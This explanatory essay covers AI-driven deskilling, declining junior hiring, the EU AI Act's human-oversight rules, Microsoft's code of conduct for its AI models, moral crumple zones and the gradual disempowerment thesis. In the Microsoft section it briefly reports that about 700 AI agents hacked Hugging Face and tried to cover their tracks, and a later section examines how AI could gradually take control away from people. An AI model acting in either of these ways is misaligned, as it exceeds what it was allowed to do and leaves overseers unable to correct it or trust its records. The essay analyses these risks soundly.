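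The hospital staff Ehsan and colleagues followed for a year described fading skills and a fear of becoming AI babysitters. One dosimetrist, who used to prepare three or four treatment plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. A couple of them took longer than they used to when the researchers asked them to make a plan without AI, though this was an informal exercise and not a measured test.

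A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now he did so less often. His complaint is more worrying for checking than the dosimetrists' loss of speed, because someone who plans slowly can still recognise a bad plan. But nobody tested whether he missed more errors.

### Whether beginners learn less with AI

Researchers can test beginners more easily, by randomly giving some of them AI and then taking it away. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that used an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*,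 a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked for explanations or worked to understand the code, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left most of the thinking to AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. The groups were very small, and people chose their own approach. More than half of all participants had at least seven years' experience, so they were beginners only with this library.

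Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found smaller effects with school-level fractions. In their first experiment, people who had just lost access to GPT-5 solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had it solved 74%. Much of this gap may come from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it.

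A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, fixed this by testing everyone before AI was available. The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%), or 0.20 standard deviations. People who had mainly asked AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had mainly asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so some people may have stopped trying when the AI was taken away, without having lost any skill.

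AI can also improve what people can do without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials with evidence of both improvement and decline in people's unaided skills.

| Participants | What the AI did | Later results without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school mathematics students | Answered freely | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Another group in the same trial | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference |
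| 120 people studying a subject | Answered freely | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| 211 people in a supervised trial | Answered freely | 0.27 standard deviations higher |
| 968 people practising empathic communication | Assessed their attempts and guided them | 0.98 standard deviations higher |

Fan thinks people learn when they do the thinking and AI comments on it. The school trial is the strongest evidence for this, because the researchers, not the students, decided who got hints. Among the 211 people in the fourth row, those who used AI to explain concepts gained most, but they may have been keener learners to begin with. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more, while how often they asked for help made no difference once the researchers accounted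 for effort and initial ability.

Most of these experiments are short, and many test people minutes after they stop using AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish a lasting loss of skill. The experiments do show that a junior employee can hand in good work while learning very little, and her manager would not notice this from the work.

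### Fewer jobs for beginners

Junior workers can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

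The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. It is largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The Missing Junior Loop predicts this pattern, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

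Another explanation is interest rates, which Google economists blamed, according to Fortune (2026). *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Graduates from 2021 onwards also entered exposed jobs at lower rates, and that gap opened before ChatGPT too.

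*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for it. If AI were replacing juniors, one would expect those firms to hire fewer of them. But the Danish data end in December 2024, and firms without AI may have held back on hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon.

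Brynjolfsson and colleagues dispute the interest-rate explanation because the gap kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. Both sides could be right if something else started the decline and AI prolonged it.

Graduates who can't find work get no practice, whether the cause is AI or interest rates, so the cause matters less for the supply of experts than for the debate about AI and jobs. But hiring should recover by itself if interest rates caused the drop, and it may not if AI did.

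### Skills nobody missed and other ways to learn

People have lost many skills to machines without harm. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, but calculators are more reliable, and a second calculator can check the first. The engineer needs only a rough idea of how large the answer should be. Some of the analyst's skills will probably become unnecessary too, such as adding up a company's debts by hand, if AI almost never makes a mistake when doing it.

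Fan argues that AI differs from earlier tools, which took over simpler mental work and led schools to teach harder skills. Students now hand the harder work to AI too. In a study of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, the most common kinds of work were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). It is less clear what schools should teach now.

Professional Go players chose better moves after AlphaGo, which shows that people can learn from a machine that beats them. But they study its moves and then have to play without it. Entrants in major programming contests also have to perform without AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a practice website where they could use AI, and linked them to two major contests that ban it and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who used AI to support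 their practice and excluding those who used it as a substitute, but offices have no such contest to separate these two groups among their junior staff.

Simulation could replace some of the lost practice. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes an experiment in which surgical trainees stitched kidney tissue with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They did better than other trainees even in three tests without the guidance.

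In Catalini and colleagues' equation, if g is 0.3, halving routine work cuts the growth of new expertise to 62% of its former rate. If juniors spend the lost hours in a simulator that teaches half as much per hour as the work did, the rate recovers to 82%. Juniors used to earn their salaries by building spreadsheets while they learned, but simulator hours produce nothing a client would buy, so somebody has to pay for them.

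Simulators also need realistic cases with known answers. A hospital has thousands of old scans whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. A pension fund's old investments are less useful, because luck affected their results.

### What a checker has to be able to do

A checker does not need every skill of the person who used to do the work. Shen and Tamkin divide programming into writing code, reading it, finding errors and understanding the concepts behind it. They expect the low-level parts of writing code, such as remembering the exact form of a command, to matter less. A person needs the other three skills to supervise AI.

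Unfortunately, people often learn those three by doing the first. Shen and Tamkin attribute the better quiz scores of programmers who worked without AI to the errors they had to fix themselves. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never learn to recognise its mistakes. It acknowledges that nobody has directly shown deskilling in that profession.

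The analyst's successor could probably leave the wording and arithmetic to AI, but she would still have to learn what makes 7% growth plausible. A trainer could teach that with old memos containing planted errors. Spotting omissions is harder to teach this way, because nothing in a finished draft shows that a lawsuit was left out. To practice, she could list a company's main risks before she sees the AI's list, and sometimes write a whole memo from scratch.

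Some of the hospital staff invented exercises like these. One made at least one plan a week without AI. Another got colleagues to predict the AI's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. They thought this kept them sharp, but Ehsan and colleagues did not measure whether it did. No one has shown how much unaided work a beginner needs to become an expert checker either. The learning experiments last from a few minutes to a semester, while the analyst had twelve years, so a fund that tells its juniors to write one memo in ten without AI is guessing at how many they need.

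## Keeping public decisions in human hands

Governments use AI in decisions that people can't avoid by switching to another provider, such as who receives a benefit, who waits for trial in jail and whom an army attacks. Lawmakers, AI companies and heads of state have promised to keep humans in charge of such decisions, but they have been vaguer about what those humans must be able to do.

### What the rules require

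Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education, lending, policing and the courts. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
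- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output, or not use the system at all
- stop it safely, for example with a stop button.

An official could have every ability on this list and still lack what the analyst lacked, because she might never see the options the system discarded, or might have two minutes per case and no way to work out a decision herself. The item on automation bias is also weak, because people can know about a bias and still have it. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

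The article's strictest rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If checkers missed wrong matches as often as the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study missed wrong suggestions, and erred independently, a wrong match could get past two inexperienced checkers up to 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and past two experts up to 30% (0.55 × 0.55). EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities, who are among the most likely users.

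None of these duties applies yet. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, covers the changes that a regulation of 8 July 2026 made to the Act. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices. The high-risk rules probably won't cover the analyst's system, since choosing investments is not a listed use.

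EU judges have already gone further in one respect. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted an older data-protection rule against purely automated decisions. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. In effect, the court looked at who had real authority and did not treat a bank employee's formal approval as decisive.

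Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires the company's models to accept interruption, correction and shutdown, stay within their authorised task, and never hide traces of their actions from human auditors, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if the only way to finish it is to break a rule. Microsoft had a recent reason to worry about hidden traces, because Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks.

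Microsoft has not yet trained any model on its code of conduct for AI, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that the company calls the code a "north star" and accepts that written objectives alone cannot ensure good behaviour. Even if a model followed the code perfectly, its willingness to accept correction would be of little use to a supervisor who can't tell when it needs correcting. The code also takes precedence over the operator's policies, which take precedence over the user's instructions. A ministry that used such a model would therefore work within limits chosen by a company rather than an electorate, though many of these limits are sensible, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons.

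The American and Chinese statements of November 2026 are the least precise. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the next day they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "major" military operations, which is much narrower. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump mentioned "joint guardrails".

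Bessent described the agreement in a television interview, and the White House did not reply in time to The Epoch Times' request for more detail, according to Frudd. Xinhua's wording of Xi's remark does not mention military decisions. In 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing. Bessent's spoken summary does not make clear whether "involved" means a commander who chooses the target or an operator who has twenty seconds to approve a list of targets.

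### The MABA-MABA trap

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a human to automated decisions without working out what the human is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that engineers have used since the 1950s to divide up work. A lawmaker falls into the trap by noticing that an algorithm lacks something, such as compassion or common sense, and requiring a human because humans have it.

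Pairing a person with an AI system doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. A judge who sees a risk score before she meets the defendant may interpret everything he says in light of the score, in which case her common sense is no longer an independent check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out that when a system draws on thousands of data points, a person can't sift through them all to check whether its answer is wrong. Yet more than forty US government policies require some kind of human involvement or oversight.

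Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide first which job the human is there to do, and they distinguish nine such jobs. The table shows six of them. The last column, which is not part of their scheme, suggests what each job would require.

| Role | Purpose | What the human would need |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors and bias | Enough skill and information to judge the case alone |
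| Resilience | Take over when the system fails | Recent practice without it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Knowledge of the actual reasons |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | Time to listen, and power to act on what she hears |
| Accountability | Answer for the result | Power to change it |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Permission to be slow |

Hearing appeals from benefit claimants and looking for errors in the benefit formula call for different people. An official who hears appeals needs patience and discretion but little knowledge of statistics, while someone who checks the formula may never need to meet a claimant. If a law requires only "human oversight", an agency can hire one person and say she does both jobs.

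Crootof and colleagues propose regulating the whole system of human and machine, as governments already do with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. American law limits how long train crews may work, and reactor operators have to keep passing tests. A similar rule for benefit decisions might cap the number of cases per official and require the agency to plant known errors. This costs more than a one-line rule, and regulators would have to repeat the work for every kind of decision, which probably explains why one-line rules are popular. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a negative example, and its oversight article has changed little since then.

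### Blame without control

A human who corrects almost nothing can still be useful to an organisation as someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish points out that while a car's crumple zone protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its owners by leaving the nearest person to take the blame.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes rather than on how automation had deprived them of practice.

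Elish argues that people in a crumple zone tend to get more blame than their share of control would justify, even when they deserve some of it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking down. The driver deserved some of the blame and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, which had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

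They may even blame themselves. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. One member was a person, and the other was either an AI system or a human colleague. The story did not show which of them had caused the mistake. Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the other member's) to 100 (all the person's).

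| Study | Who judged | Person's share with AI | Person's share with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | An outsider | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | An outsider | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | The person | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | An outsider | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | The person | 56 | 45 |

The direction of the effect is surprising, because people usually protect themselves when something goes wrong, and an unpopular machine seems easy to blame. The main reason seems to be that participants saw the AI as less free to choose what it did. In the second study, this perception statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. Neither feeling threatened by AI nor believing that it lacks a mind explained the effect.

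The studies used only imagined bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister them. In the first study, participants still gave the AI slightly more than half of the responsibility. They may have assumed that a person working with AI can overrule it. Giving the person a larger share is reasonable if so, but unfair if the person could not have overruled the AI in practice. Nyilasy and colleagues see a possible benefit, since somebody at least feels responsible, but they warn of scapegoating and of firms learning the wrong lesson from failures. The analyst already gets little real credit for good memos, and these results suggest that she would take much of the blame for a bad one, which would give the fund less reason to examine the system.

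### Gradual disempowerment

Even if officials got the time, skill and power they need for each decision, institutions could still become less responsive to what people want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a six-step argument that this could happen without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
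2. Two things keep them responsive. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions also need people's work.
3. If AI does the work, the second pressure disappears and the first weakens. A strike achieves little when the employer doesn't need the strikers.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
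5. Trouble spreads from one institution to another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on influencing laws and public opinion.
6. If all of them drift together, people eventually lose the ability to direct resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently and perhaps even to the point where they can't meet their basic needs.

Most consumers have money to spend because somebody needs their work. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. People rarely notice this pressure because it has always been there. If the state were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

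People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. In the invented example below, spending that people direct grows 2% a year and spending that AI systems direct grows 15%.

| Year | Directed by people | Directed by AI | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 134 | 164 | 45% |
| 40 | 199 | 2,679 | 7% |

After 40 years, people spend more than twice as much as they did at the start but direct only 7% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses also outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities hard to afford.

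The argument assumes that AI becomes good and cheap enough to replace people in nearly every role, including soldiers and officials, and that any firm or country that holds back loses out to its competitors. It also assumes that governments fail to act together to stop this while they still can. The first assumption is much more plausible than it was when the paper came out in January 2025, but it is still a forecast, and employment data so far show little displacement. The paper's claim that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome is easier to accept than its suggestion that those who resist will inevitably lose.

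*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion even for benevolent AI. People would hand over one decision after another because the AI decides better, until humanity lived under something like a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian power over someone's affairs. Krook regards this loss of autonomy as a harm that no reward could make up for.

That premise is strong, since people give up some autonomy for convenience all the time. The analogy also omits the reassuring fact that a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage her own affairs, not for someone whose neighbour would manage them better. Being outperformed has never been enough to lose the right to decide, and the law would have to change to make it enough. Krook would answer that institutions will come to prefer the machine's decisions anyway, and this could happen without any change in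 the law, much as the fund's committee stopped asking the analyst.

### Whether votes and property are enough

Pensioners are the best evidence against gradual disempowerment. Most do no paid work and few are the best reasoners in their country, yet politicians court them for their votes and companies court them for their money. Voting rights and property don't depend on being useful or clever. If both survive, people who lose their jobs to AI could live like pensioners, on shares and public payments, and still vote out a government they dislike.

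This example is imperfect because pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs. Rights also need enforcing, which humans have done so far. The hardliners' coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because soldiers would not storm the parliament building. A government with AI-run security forces might not face such a refusal, so human involvement in military decisions protects a country's own citizens as well as its enemies.

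Oil-rich countries are the closest thing to a historical test, because their governments also depend less on their people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that these countries tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made countries less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and still is. This suggests that rights are safer if people have them before the money arrives, as citizens of today's democracies do. But Norway also continued to need its teachers, police and taxpayers, so it tests only part of the theory.

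Ownership protects people's income better than it protects their control. A shareholder whose company relies on AI for every important decision is like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss: she is richer than before but seldom makes the decisions. She can still sell her shares or vote to replace the managers, which is very useful if she can tell when to do it. But many people own almost nothing and would have to depend on their votes as citizens.

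Well-aligned AI might also strengthen citizens. Someone with a good AI assistant can read a 900-page bill in an evening and find the clause a lobbyist wrote. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system obey its user is not enough, since a company's AI will obey the company. That is true, but it shows only that citizens and companies alike will have better tools. Who benefits more may depend on things governments can affect, such as whether citizens' assistants are as good as the ones ministries and companies use.

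### Arrangements that leave people in control

People who know less than an expert can still set the expert's goals and limits. The British government sets an inflation target, and since 1997 the Bank of England has chosen the interest rates to meet it. If inflation misses the 2% target by more than a percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter. Ministers don't need to understand the Bank's models to see that it has missed. This works because anyone can check inflation against the target, but few public goals are that easy to measure. An AI system told to make schools better would have to decide what "better" means, and Park's results suggest that its vendor's priorities would influence the answer. Limits are often easier to check than goals. A council can verify that a system never cut anyone's benefit by more than 5% without a hearing, even if nobody can verify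 that its decisions were wise.

Taking small, reversible steps reduces the need to judge a decision in advance. The evidence from software is moderately encouraging, since the developers whom He and colleagues followed doubled their output without reversing a larger share of it. Public decisions are harder to undo. From 2015, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used crude automated averages of people's income to claim back welfare payments, with far less human checking than before. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people before it abandoned the scheme. It could refund the money but not undo years of distress. A trial on 500 people, with the first debts checked by hand, would probably have exposed the fault.

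Officials also need time. In the experiment described in Communications of the ACM, devices that slowed people down helped them resist bad advice from AI. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet returning to base as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Humans were in the loop throughout, but a British inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that the system would probably have corrected its classification if they had waited. A minute's delay could be fatal if the missile is real, so armies can't always give operators more time, but they can decide in advance which weapons may fire only after a longer review.

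Extra time does little for an official who doesn't know the subject, so public bodies also need experts who are independent of both the system's supplier and the minister who bought it. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Wu and colleagues' medical tests suggest that independence matters for AI reviewers too. Independent investigators have probably helped make flying safer, though nobody has separated their effect from that of better aircraft. Governments would also have to pay these experts to keep practising without AI, or the experts would gradually lose the skill they are consulted for.

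### Keeping a decision human at a cost in accuracy

People sometimes want a human to decide even when a machine would do better, and this can do serious harm. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied the judges in New York City who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. In their simulations, an algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Judges may have had aims that the algorithm ignored, so the true figure could be lower. But if even a quarter of that reduction is real, many people are in jail because a human, rather than the algorithm, made the decision.

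One argument for accepting this is that people obey decisions they regard as fair. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler found from surveys in Chicago that people's respect for police and courts depended heavily on whether the authorities had treated them fairly, and less on whether they got the outcome they wanted. That research predates modern AI, and people don't always see human decisions as fairer. The Minecraft players hired by Dong and colleagues felt less wronged by a low rating from an AI manager than by one from a person. A defendant who expects prejudice from a judge may well prefer to have an algorithm decide.

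A better argument, which doesn't depend on how people feel, is that voters are entitled to choose policies because they have to live with the results, even if their choices aren't the most accurate. Few people would replace an election with a forecast of the votes, however good the forecast. The same reasoning covers many decisions about goals, such as how much extra crime a city should accept in order to jail fewer people who haven't been convicted. An algorithm can calculate that trade-off, but this doesn't entitle it or its vendor to decide how much crime to accept.

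This argument covers fewer decisions than it may seem to. Once a city has openly chosen how much risk to accept, whether a particular defendant will flee is mostly a question of fact, and there is a strong case for leaving the estimate to the more accurate forecaster. A defendant could still have a right to a hearing before someone who can release him, because the estimate may rest on a false record or a mistaken identity. The judge would need enough time to listen to him and the power to depart from the estimate without risking her career, because if she always follows it, the city is paying for a hearing that can't change the outcome.
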